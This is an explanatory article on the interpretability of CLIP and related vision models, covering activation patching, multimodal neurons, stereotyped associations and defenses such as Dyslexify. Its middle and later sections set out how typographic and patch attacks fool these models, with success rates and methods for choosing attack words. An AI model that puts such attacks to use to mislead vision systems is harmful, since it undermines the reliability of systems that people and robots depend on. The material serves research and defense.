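The dose is 1 if v = a, which leaves the unit unchanged, and −1 if v = a′, which is a full swap. When v is halfway between a and a′, the dose is 0 and the unit no longer distinguishes the two inputs. With a = 6 and a′ = 2, setting the unit to zero gives a dose of (0 − 8)/4 = −2. This pushes the unit well past its value on the partner input, rather than only removing its information.

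The scale can also be used to test for compensation. If a later component starts to help only once the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat as the dose falls from 1 and then rise. In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues instead found that the contributions of 68 of 81 later components varied roughly linearly with the dose between 1 and −1. Nobody appears to have repeated this test on an image classifier. The dog-head circuit would be a natural place to try it.

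Copying activations can still create combinations that don't normally occur. If a researcher replaces only the fur channel in a photograph of a dog with its activation from a photograph of a car, later layers receive signals for a snout and two eyes but none for fur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often take a network outside its natural range of activity. This is sometimes harmless, but it sometimes triggers behavior that the network would not otherwise show. Using pairs of images that differ in only one respect reduces the risk, because most of the copied activations then match the ones they replace.

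## What are CLIP's multimodal neurons, and how were they found?

Multimodal neurons respond to one subject in forms that look nothing alike. Goh, Olah and colleagues found and named them in OpenAI's CLIP, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One of these neurons fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider".

### Learning from captions

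CLIP learned from images paired with ordinary text, rather than from labeled photographs as InceptionV1 did. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

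CLIP has two halves, one for images and one for text. Each half turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and both lists have the same length. In each training step, CLIP receives N images and their N captions. It computes the cosine sᵢⱼ between the embeddings of image i and caption j for every combination, and then the probability that caption j belongs to image i:

p(j | i) = exp(c sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(c sᵢₖ)

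The number c sets how strongly small differences in the cosine affect the probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the weights. Training raises the probability of the correct caption for each image and, using the same formula with images and captions swapped, the probability of the correct image for each caption.

Suppose there are two captions, and the cosine is 0.30 for the right one and 0.25 for the wrong one. Near the start of training, c is about 14 and the right caption gets a probability of 0.67. At the highest value allowed, c = 100, it gets 0.99. In actual training, CLIP had to pick each caption out of N = 32,768. Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more slowly because people can describe the same picture in many ways.

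The trained model can sort pictures into categories it was never trained on. A user writes a short caption for each category, and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the picture's. On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's training photographs.

Matching images to captions takes more than recognizing objects. A caption may name the politician, country or holiday shown in a photograph, and writing in the picture may help identify the right caption.

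Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image half, which never receives the caption. When they write that a neuron responds to text, they mean words visible in the picture. Training directly rewards the two halves for matching a photo of a spider with its caption, but it is less obvious that a single neuron in the image half should respond to both a spider and a picture of the word "spider".

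The researchers found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but concentrated on a mid-sized one called RN50x4, whose last convolutional layer has 2,560 neurons. An experimental version of CLIP that learned to predict captions word by word seemed to have similar features, so training a model to match images with captions may not be essential for these features to form.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

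The comparison that frames their paper comes from neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One unit, in a part of the brain involved in memory, fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other pictures of Catwoman.

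Goh and colleagues set this unit beside a neuron from CLIP and one from InceptionV1:

| Picture shown | Human "Halle Berry" unit | CLIP neuron 244 | InceptionV1 neuron 483 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Halle Berry, also in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | People's faces |
| Drawings | Halle Berry | Spider-Man, and spider-themed icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

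The CLIP neuron resembles the human one more closely than the InceptionV1 neuron does. But the human unit distinguished Halle Berry from other women in the same costume, while the CLIP neuron fires for spiders as well as Spider-Man, so it seems to respond to an association more than an identity. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics and warn that the term "concept neurons" could encourage people to read too much into them.

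Human neurons can also respond to associated people. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021), a well-known neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. CLIP has a *Friends* neuron that fires for Aniston.

In the 2005 recordings, only 8 of the 132 units that responded to any picture responded to both a person and a written name, though the researchers didn't test names in every session. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found that 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown also responded to the written name of what it showed. The two studies selected units differently, so the proportions aren't directly comparable, but such cells are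 evidently not anomalies.

Neither result implies one neuron per person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected that interpretation, partly because some units responded to two different people. They also had time to show only about 90 pictures in a session. If each neuron responded to just one of the thousands of people and things a patient knew, the researchers would seldom have shown a picture that made a recorded neuron respond.

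Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells in the amygdala and hippocampus fired more while patients recalled a story item, before its picture appeared. CLIP's neurons can't do this, because its image half responds only to the picture it receives and has no memory of earlier ones.

### What the optimized images contributed

According to the paper's author notes, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man neuron in dataset examples, not through feature visualization.

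To name other neurons, the team used three kinds of evidence: optimized images, dataset examples, and a list of the English words that most activated each neuron. A program made the list by drawing each word as a picture and running it through the network. Of the three, the word list is the best evidence that a neuron responds to writing, because each picture contains only the word, without other objects such as the comic book in a photograph of the word "spider" on its cover.

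The optimized images mostly added detail to what the other evidence suggested. For example, one neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name, and its optimized image shows him as a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. The researchers learned something new from at least one image. The optimized image for a South Africa neuron contained the word "Imbewu", which they then found was the title of a South African television drama. As with the high-low frequency detectors, they can't just have seen what they expected to see, though this is only one anecdote.

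### Families of neurons

The team sorted selected neurons into families by hand. Besides people, emotions and regions of the world, there are neurons for religions, brands, art styles, holidays, seasons and fictional universes, and some that respond to the number of people or things in a picture. A yellow neuron fires for the color and for the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that respond to both a color and its written name, including some in earlier layers than where previous work had found multimodal neurons. The network may be able to connect colors with words in earlier layers because color is a simple property.

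CLIP represents most people with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated one. For example, the Donald Trump neuron also fires weakly for his vice president, Mike Pence. Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every model. They suspect that his fame and the strong public reactions to him both play a part, though they collected no direct evidence for this. The training data dates from 2019, when he was president.

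Region neurons respond to geographic areas as large as a hemisphere or as small as the US West Coast. They respond to an area's place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and faces, and many also respond to its location on an unlabeled world map. By a conservative count, they make up about 4 percent of the layer. A neuron might respond weakly to a coastline by accident, so the team recommended testing several maps as well as country and city names.

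Galleries of selected neurons don't show how typical those neurons are, so the team also examined a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 38 (76 percent) interpretable and 9 (18 percent) polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things that were understandable individually. They couldn't explain the other 3 (6 percent).

The 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure runs from 64 to 88 percent. It follows from the usual formula for a proportion p in a sample of n:

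p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.76 ± 1.96 √(0.76 × 0.24/50) = 0.76 ± 0.12

The interval accounts for chance in which neurons were sampled but not for mistakes in judging them, and the judges were the people who had developed the explanations. A neuron could count as interpretable because the pictures that activate it most strongly share an obvious theme, even if that theme predicts little about how it usually fires.

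When Zimmermann and colleagues gave people photographs as references, the later layers of two networks trained like CLIP were easier to interpret than the early ones. The trend was much weaker in networks of the same designs trained only on ImageNet. This makes it plausible that the last layer is unusually easy to interpret.

Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things whose names share letters. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" and suggest that the network may have confused the words early in training and never fully separated them. They could not rule out coincidence, because with thousands of neurons in a layer and many written words, some of these overlaps could occur by chance.

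### Drawing one side of a neuron at a time

A neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a word is hard to represent in one optimized image. The optimization may blend all three into nonsense or show only one of them.

Output units of ordinary classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, point out that a "grocery store" unit has to fire for both rows of fruit and the front of a shop. To visualize each kind of image separately, they sorted a category's training photographs into ten clusters by how similar the network's activations were, then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster. They started optimization from each average instead of from noise. One run generated shelves of produce, and another generated a storefront.

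For CLIP, Goh developed faceted feature visualization, in which the researcher chooses a theme, such as faces, text, logos or buildings. The program maximizes

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here x is the image, g(x) is the list of activations it produces in an earlier layer, and f computes the chosen neuron's activation from that list. The first term is therefore the ordinary objective.

The second term steers the image toward the theme. The list w comes from a linear probe trained to distinguish pictures of the theme from general photographs. If the theme is faces, w is positive for earlier units typical of faces and negative for units typical of other pictures. ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to those earlier units, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each earlier unit contributes to the neuron. The term is large when the contributions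 come from units typical of the theme.

A happiness neuron with three inputs shows why the gradient is there. Let the inputs be s for a smile, n for a nose and l for the letters of "joy", and suppose that

f = 2s + 2l

The nose has no effect. The gradient is (2, 0, 2), and a probe for faces might give w = (1, 1, −1). Simply adding wᵀg to the objective gives 3s + n + l, which rewards the program for drawing a nose that does nothing for the neuron. The faceted objective gives

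2s + 2l + (2s + 0n − 2l) = 4s

Only the smile remains. Changing the theme to text, with w = (−1, −1, 1), gives 4l, and the program draws the letters.

Goh and colleagues tried the simpler version and reported that the version with the gradient produced much better images, though they gave no measurement. With the face theme, the images for emotion neurons showed smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces.

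These pictures have to be read differently from ordinary optimized images. If a researcher asks for a face, a face appears because of the request. The expression on the face is the evidence about the neuron, because the theme did not specify it. To find out whether the neuron responds strongly to faces at all, researchers have to measure its activation or use photographs.

The team had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why. In 2025, Görgün and colleagues found that most methods still struggle to produce readable images for newer, more complex networks, and that every method they tried, including their own, has trouble with complicated spatial arrangements.

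### What weaker firing revealed

The best evidence about what makes these neurons fire comes from blind labeling of pictures from every level of activation, a method Cammarata had used on a curve detector. Finding pictures for the highest levels required searching through millions of images.

The researchers labeled about 650 pictures for the Trump neuron. Among pictures that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 percent were related to Trump. "Related" covers more than his face, since the neuron also responds to effigies, caricatures and campaign hats. The result supports the neuron's name for strong activations but, as with the curve detector, doesn't show how often the neuron fails to respond to pictures related to Trump.

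A second test started from people instead of activations. The team searched the web for photographs of public figures speaking at a microphone, which kept the setting roughly constant, and compared the typical activation for each person. Photographs of Trump produced by far the strongest activation, while those of his associates Pence and Steve Bannon produced weaker ones.

The neuron's most negative values were just as specific. While labeling, the researchers noticed that four pictures related to Black and gay rights all produced strongly negative values. Because four is a small sample, they then took the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" without first looking at the activations. These pictures reliably fell about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. But the network passes negative values on as zero, so the neuron's output is the same for a rainbow flag as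 for any other picture that doesn't activate it. The negative values are therefore evidence about the connections into the neuron, but they reveal little about its influence.

The same procedure gave a more troubling result for a neuron that the team associated with East Africa. Flags, country names, maps and other national symbols activated it most strongly. Most of the pictures that activated it at medium strength instead seemed to be about ethnicity. The researchers suggest that flags are strong evidence of a region but rare, and that every photograph of people contains the weaker evidence of their appearance.

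Medium activations are also far more common than strong ones. If pictures became ten times rarer with every 5 standard deviations of activation, there would be 10,000 pictures at 10 standard deviations for each one at 30. An optimized image or a page of top photographs might then show a harmless collection of flags and names, although the neuron would mostly be firing at people's appearance, which is what matters when checking a model for bias.

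The neuron's name is also questionable. In the labeling results, the country name that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. The researchers admitted that they lacked the cultural knowledge to work out how CLIP's three Africa neurons differ.

### Raising emotion neurons on a blank image

All of this concerns what activates the neurons. To study what they do to CLIP's answers, Goh and colleagues used the fact that little happens between this layer and the final score. The network combines the activations from different positions, multiplies them by weights and compares the result with the text embedding. Ignoring the details of how it combines positions, the score for an image and a caption is approximately

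score = xᵀWt / (|x| |t|)

where x is the list of neuron activations, t is the text embedding and W is a table of weights. For a fixed caption, Wt gives one number per neuron, showing how much that neuron counts for or against the caption.

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so the team examined how the network combines neurons to represent other emotions. They computed Wt for captions such as "I am feeling jealous", found the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the others, and removed by hand some that respond to bigrams (pairs of neighboring letters or words). The result for "jealous" was a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, for "bored" relaxed plus grumpy, and for "surprised" celebration plus shock.

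If the weights for "jealous" were 0.6 on success and 0.5 on grumpiness, a picture that activates the two neurons at 4 and 2 would score 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.4 before the division by the lengths. A picture that activates only the success neuron, also at 4, would score 2.4.

The formula leaves out part of the network, so the researchers checked it with an intervention. For each emotion word in their published examples, they took the neuron with the largest weight, ran CLIP on a blank image and raised that neuron's activation. The score for the word went up, as predicted.

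This test checks the model's output, and the researchers wrote down their prediction first, so it is better evidence than reading weights alone. But only one step of combining positions and one set of weights separate the neurons from the score, so the test was very unlikely to fail unless the approximation was badly wrong. Goh and colleagues note that the approximation works best when all positions in the image look alike, as they nearly do in a blank image.

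The test raised the activation of only the top neuron for each word. It therefore supports the claim that the success neuron raises the score for *jealous*, but not the fuller claim that *jealous* combines success and grumpiness. The team also did not report how large the increases were or whether the scores for unrelated emotions rose too. A stricter test would use photographs of people, silence the grumpy neuron and check whether the score for *jealous* falls more than the score for *proud*.

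They also ran the calculation in reverse, searching for the caption that best matches a given neuron. The results included "omg!" for the shocked neuron and "corrections inmate" for a neuron that responds to prisons. These were the best of 28 results for each search, so they are more useful as illustrations of the neurons' meanings than as tests.

Another experiment trained a new classifier for ImageNet's categories on top of CLIP's neurons, using about three neurons per category. The right answer was among its top five guesses 56.4 percent of the time. That is poor for a classifier but remarkable for so few neurons, and it shows how much information individual neurons carry. It doesn't show that CLIP itself relies on those neurons when it matches a picture to a caption. The team also used written words to change CLIP's classifications, but these typographic attacks alter the picture, not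 a neuron.

### Stereotypes in the associations

Neurons that reflect associations on the internet also reflect its prejudices. OpenAI's announcement listed a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Some of the emotion recipes also contain prejudiced associations. The weights for "pressured" include a neuron for Asian culture, and those for "confident" include one for overweight people.

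Goh and colleagues repeated the comparison for Islam and terrorism using the whole layer, because the rest of the layer might distinguish two meanings that share one neuron. They drew words as pictures, recorded all the activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Without the subtraction, almost any two words produce similar activations, because both are black letters on a white background. "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine of about 0.98 before the subtraction, mostly because of this shared background. After it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine of 0.52, higher than for any other word that didn't contain "terror", so the association doesn't come from one neuron alone.

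A neuron's associations don't show how it affects CLIP's answers. The researchers point out that a neuron for hateful content could even help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. They treated the associations as warnings of biases to look for, and did not measure how silencing the neurons would change CLIP's captions.

### The missing San Francisco neuron

The team also looked for a San Francisco neuron, because CLIP could often tell that their own photographs were taken in San Francisco and sometimes even recognized the neighborhood. They did not find one. They also examined which neurons contributed to CLIP's answer, but could not break it down into understandable parts such as "California" and "city".

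OpenAI suspects that the network stores this information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form. This is a reasonable guess, since Gorton found missing curve detectors in InceptionV1 by searching for combinations of neurons. A catalog of neurons, however well labeled, therefore can't show that CLIP lacks a concept or an association. A stereotype spread over many neurons would be as hard to find in such a catalog as San Francisco was.

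## Did the neurons lead to typographic attacks, and do the attacks confirm them?

A typographic attack changes a model's answer by putting written words into the picture. Goh and colleagues stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple and photographed it. CLIP classified the picture as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that CLIP's confidence was higher for this answer than for the bare apple. OpenAI pointed out that the attack requires only pen and paper.

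The paper introduces the attacks as a consequence of the multimodal neurons. If neurons react strongly to writing, then writing should be able to change the model's answers. The evidence that the neurons led to the attacks, and that the attacks' success confirms this account of the neurons, is weaker than it looks.

### A thousand photographs with words on them

A few labeled objects are too small a sample to measure how often the attack works, so the team automated it. A program added the same text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack counted as successful if the text changed the classifier's top answer to the target category.

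| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the team found the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | Searching category names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

These figures and the apple result come from different classifiers. Goh and colleagues describe the apple result as "zero-shot", meaning that CLIP compared the picture with a caption for each category. The table's results come from linear probes trained on ImageNet's labels using the activations of CLIP's image half. The attacked probe is also different from, and much more accurate than, the simple one with about three neurons per category. Its first guess was right for 74.2 percent of the unaltered photographs.

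A linear probe learns from photographs which activations go with each category, without ever receiving a caption or the category's name. If printing "trash" on a picture of a dog makes the probe classify it as "waste container", the word must produce activations similar to those from photographs of bins. This supports the idea that CLIP's image half represents written words and photographed objects in overlapping ways.

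A less interesting explanation for some of the results is that the probe may have learned to associate the writing itself with the category, since many real bins have words such as "trash" printed on them. Photographs of Siamese cats rarely contain the word "meow", so the 46.5 percent for "meow" is more informative than the 95.4 percent for "trash".

### Where the idea came from

According to the paper's author notes, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. After the discovery that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research direction. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked with linear probes and in the zero-shot setting.

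According to the notes, the idea came from CLIP's behavior, not from a picture of a neuron. The notes don't describe how the team discovered that CLIP classified images by their text, so the neurons may have played some part in that discovery.

The neurons had a clearer role in the choice of words. For the piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat attacks, the researchers looked for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. One neuron responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and "$". Another responds to waste containers, necklaces and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". For the rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library attacks, they searched all of ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked as attacks.

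Anyone who can run CLIP can search through category names without examining neurons, but that search could never have found "meow" or "$$$", which aren't category names. A dictionary search would probably have found "meow" and "trash", and a person might have guessed them. Examining the neurons shortened the search, led to at least one string that isn't in a dictionary, and provided a possible explanation of why it works.

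The paper doesn't specify how much the team relied on optimized images to choose the words for the attacks. Voss studied the neurons' responses to dictionary words only after finishing the work on attacks, so the team may have chosen the words from optimized images, dataset examples or both.

The success rates can't show whether inspecting neurons finds better words than searching category names. The table has only one attack from the search, and the search had already discarded names that didn't work.

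### What a successful attack shows

In the "$$$" attack, dollar signs put on a picture of a dog made the model classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI's announcement describes this as "forcing the finance neuron to fire", but adding dollar signs to a picture changes activations throughout the network. Forcing the neuron to fire would mean setting its activation directly, as Bau and colleagues did with door units in their image generator.

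A neuron can contribute to an attack without being necessary for it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model scores "dog" 4 points above "piggy bank" for an image. Adding dollar signs to the image raises the finance neuron's activation by 5, and its weight for "piggy bank" is 0.4, so it adds 2 points to that score. The dollar signs also raise 100 other neurons by 1 each, with weights of 0.05, which adds 5 points. The total of 7 exceeds the lead, so the attack succeeds. If a researcher silenced the finance neuron, the attack would still succeed, because the other neurons add 5 points on their own.

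If the finance neuron instead added 5 points and the others added 2, silencing the finance neuron would make the attack fail. The picture and the model's answer are the same in both cases, so the attack alone can't show whether the finance neuron is responsible. It shows that text in the image changes the output, and the whole network processes that text.

The waste-container neuron allows a more specific test, because it also responds to necklaces. If this neuron causes much of the effect, the word "trash" should raise the score for "necklace" more than the scores for other unrelated categories. General reading ability wouldn't explain that pattern. Goh and colleagues did not report this comparison.

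One of their examples suggests that a word's meaning matters. For a picture of a Chihuahua, the nine most likely answers were all dog breeds. After the program added the word "pizza", the probability of "pizza" was 83.7 percent, followed by "pretzel" at 2 percent, and "broccoli" also appeared on the list. The word seems to have made other foods more likely too. One would expect this from neurons that respond to topics, but a combination spread over hundreds of neurons could produce the same answers.

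Goh and colleagues also showed CLIP color names printed in a different color from the one they name. People find it harder to name the printed color of such words, a difficulty psychologists call the Stroop effect. CLIP had a very high error rate when it had to classify the words by their printed color.

Researchers outside OpenAI soon found similar effects. In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) put the word "bee" on a picture of an apple, and CLIP labeled it "bee" with more than 98 percent confidence. They describe CLIP as tending to "read first, look later", but some of their examples contradict this. Writing the word "bike" in small letters on a picture of an old car lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer. Adding the words "meat loaf" to an empty crossword grid did change its answer, but the added words had to be larger when other words filled the background.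 When the letters of "alphabet" were made of spider webs, CLIP answered "spider web".

These are hand-picked examples without success rates, but they suggest that text overrides the picture only when it is prominent and easy to read. The choice of word also matters. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) considers an attacker who avoids repeating the same text on many pictures because that would be easy to notice. It concludes that the similarity between the text and the picture matters in this setting. The four chosen attacks in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well a typical word would work.

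### Does CLIP mistake the apple for an iPod?

Critics soon objected that CLIP may represent both the apple and the label. The zero-shot captions are short, such as "a photo of an apple" or "a photo of an iPod". No caption describes an apple with a label on it, so CLIP can only match the image to an incomplete description.

CLIP's near certainty doesn't refute this. Suppose the picture's embedding has a cosine of 0.27 with the iPod caption and 0.24 with the apple caption. With CLIP's multiplier c at its highest value of 100, this small difference gives the iPod caption a probability of 0.95. If we add a third caption, "an apple with a label that says iPod", with a cosine of 0.32, it gets a probability of 0.99 and the iPod caption drops below 0.01, even though the picture's embedding hasn't changed.

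Experiments support the objection. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that CLIP can almost avoid typographic attacks when the prompts are more informative, and concludes that its image encoder extracts complete information from the picture. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a model whose image encoder takes instructions. Telling the model to ignore text made it more robust to stickers naming the wrong category.

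However, CLIP might choose a detailed caption just because it contains both "apple" and "iPod". A fairer test would mention the label in every caption, for example "an apple with a label that says iPod" and "a dog with a label that says iPod". The written word would then match every caption equally, so CLIP could choose correctly only if its embedding also represented the object.

The objection applies only partly to the table, because linear probes don't use captions and better wording can't help them. But a probe also has to choose one answer from 1,000 categories, so the activations may still contain information about the dog when the answer is "waste container".

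So the attacks don't show that CLIP fails to recognize the apple. This is consistent with the claim about neurons, because if some neurons respond to apples and others to both iPods and the word "iPod", a labeled apple should activate both groups.

### When small changes beat the word

In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Fort compared handwritten stickers with a more traditional kind of attack, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. When he pasted a sticker with the correct name on each of the 10,000 test pictures, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 percent.

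He then changed the pixels of pictures with stickers on them in small steps, following the gradient toward a different category. The method resembles feature visualization, but a person can hardly see the changes. These changes readily altered the model's answer, even when the sticker and the picture agreed. Adding another sticker changed the answer back, at least partly, and further pixel changes reversed it again, so the answer seemed to depend on which change came last.

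Fort also limited the changes to one part of the picture. In one example, he started with a picture of a bird with a "deer" sticker and tried to make CLIP answer "automobile". CLIP gave that answer with 98 percent confidence when he could change every pixel, and with 96 percent confidence when he left the sticker untouched. Changing only the sticker often failed, perhaps because it covers a small area.

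So a readable word doesn't always determine CLIP's answer. The changes outside the sticker may have outweighed the word, or they may have interfered with how the network processed it, since later layers combine information from the whole picture. The comparison is uneven, though, because the pixel changes use the network's gradients, while writing a word requires no knowledge of the network. Fort shows examples of these changes but doesn't report how often they succeed.

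His results are another reason not to infer too much about neurons from a successful attack. CLIP answered "automobile" for a picture that contained neither a car nor the word "automobile". An attack can succeed by slightly changing many activations, so we can't tell from its success which ones mattered.

### The baseball and the whale

Two years earlier, feature visualization had led more directly to another attack. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of the combinations of neurons that fire together in a layer of InceptionV1. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They then arranged the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they averaged the activations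 and made an optimized image of the average.

They also estimated how much each combination supports each output category by multiplying its activations by the gradient of the category's score. This let them make maps comparing two categories. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image appeared to combine a baseball's red stitching with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

If the network used the same detector to recognize baseballs and sharks, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label the picture a shark. The researchers tried this, and a small baseball changed the top answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". A larger one changed it to "baseball".

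The researchers then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended answer about two times in five, or about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with random noise to check that it wasn't just covering up evidence for the original category. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan made the network answer "wok" 45 percent of the time, and some other patches worked up to 93 percent of the time.

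This is better evidence than the typographic attacks that feature visualization is useful. The optimized image came first and led to a prediction about the network's output that turned out to be right. Few people would have thought of adding a baseball to a whale. However, Carter and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons revealed no such patches, that some images on the maps had no effect, and that other methods would probably find patches more systematically.

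The baseball attack doesn't isolate the cause inside the network either. It changes the picture, so it can't show that a detector that responds to both stitching and teeth causes the effect. A simple further test would be to paste in a plain white ball, which should work much less well if the stitching matters.

### How susceptible are newer models?

Typographic attacks still work on many models, but their effectiveness varies greatly. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside a handwritten word on a sticky note. They asked each model to choose between the object and the word, and repeated the test with the writing covered. Across 99 CLIP-like models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

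OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse than the average. Several lost around 60 points, so they chose the written word more often than the object. Training data made a difference, since a model with the same design as one of these but different training data lost only about 25 points. Model size had no noticeable effect.

Assistants that combine an image model with a large language model ranged from very susceptible to fairly robust. Some smaller open models lost 40 points or more, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8 and GPT-4o about 3. The test may exaggerate the problem because it always offers the misleading word as one of only two answers.

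One comparison also supports the objection about prompts. The largest tested version of LLaVA, an open assistant, lost 14 points, while its image encoder, which comes from OpenAI's CLIP, lost 65 when tested on its own. Unless further training changed the encoder a great deal, its activations must contain information about the object as well as the word. But smaller versions of LLaVA used the same encoder and lost about 40 points or more, so this information isn't enough to resist the attacks.

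CLIP's weakness still matters because other systems depend on CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies typographic attacks on household robots that use it. Researchers also continue to propose defenses. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes one that switches off parts of the network that pass on written words.

Newer assistants read words in pictures almost perfectly, but they are worse at recognizing how the words look. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 models on text in 26 fonts. The models nearly always recognized the color of the text but were poor at recognizing its font style. Larger models weren't reliably better, and the researchers suspect the cause is a gap in the training data.

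Newer assistants can also miss text that overlaps other text. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures that each contain two overlapping texts, one in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. People read both in 96 percent of the pictures. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, usually read the outlined text but got the shaded text right at most 1 percent of the time. A prompt that explained exactly where to look hardly helped here. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, every model read the shaded text at least 93 percent of the time.

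## Which parts of CLIP cause it to read text, and what do its neurons contribute?

Typographic attacks alter the input image, so they can't show which parts of CLIP produce the wrong answer. Later researchers changed the network instead. Most worked on versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, whereas Goh and colleagues studied a convolutional model in 2021. The designs differ enough that results from one don't transfer directly to the other.

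### Attention heads and the class token

A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, plus an extra list, the class token, which belongs to no patch. After the last layer, CLIP turns only the class token into the embedding it compares with captions.

Each layer has neurons, which work on every position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. For the class token, a head computes a weight aᵢ for every position i, with the weights adding up to 1, and contributes

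Σ aᵢ V zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the list at position i, and V is the head's table of numbers, which stays the same for every picture. When a word appears in one corner of a picture, a neuron processing that corner can affect the embedding only if later heads carry its signal to the class token.

The convolutional versions of CLIP have attention heads only in their final layer, which combines the spatial positions after the last convolution (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*).

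### Where words become readable

Hufe and colleagues searched five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, for the parts that pass on written words. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and printed the name of a wrong category at a random place on each photograph. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word.

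The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99 percent at the last layer of every model. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while the neurons' steps tended to lower it. The probes read only the class token, so they show when information about the word arrives there. The network may have recognized the word earlier, at the patches that contain it.

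The next step was to find the heads that deliver the word and switch them off. The researchers printed text at the bottom center of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

Σ (weight on patches with text) / (weight on all patches)

summed over the photographs. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the class token itself, 0.3 to the patches with text and 0.1 to the other patches. For that photograph, the fraction is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Most heads had unremarkable scores, but a few in the second half of the network stood out, and the word probe's accuracy rose only after the layers containing them.

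A head that favors the bottom of every picture would also score highly. But the highest-scoring head in the smallest model, ViT-B, did respond to text. It gave the patches more total weight when the researchers had added a word, and also in some of the unaltered photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

### Switching off the heads

Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from the highest score down. They removed a head if this made the model more accurate on photographs with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full point. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left its contribution to the patches unchanged. They call the method Dyslexify.

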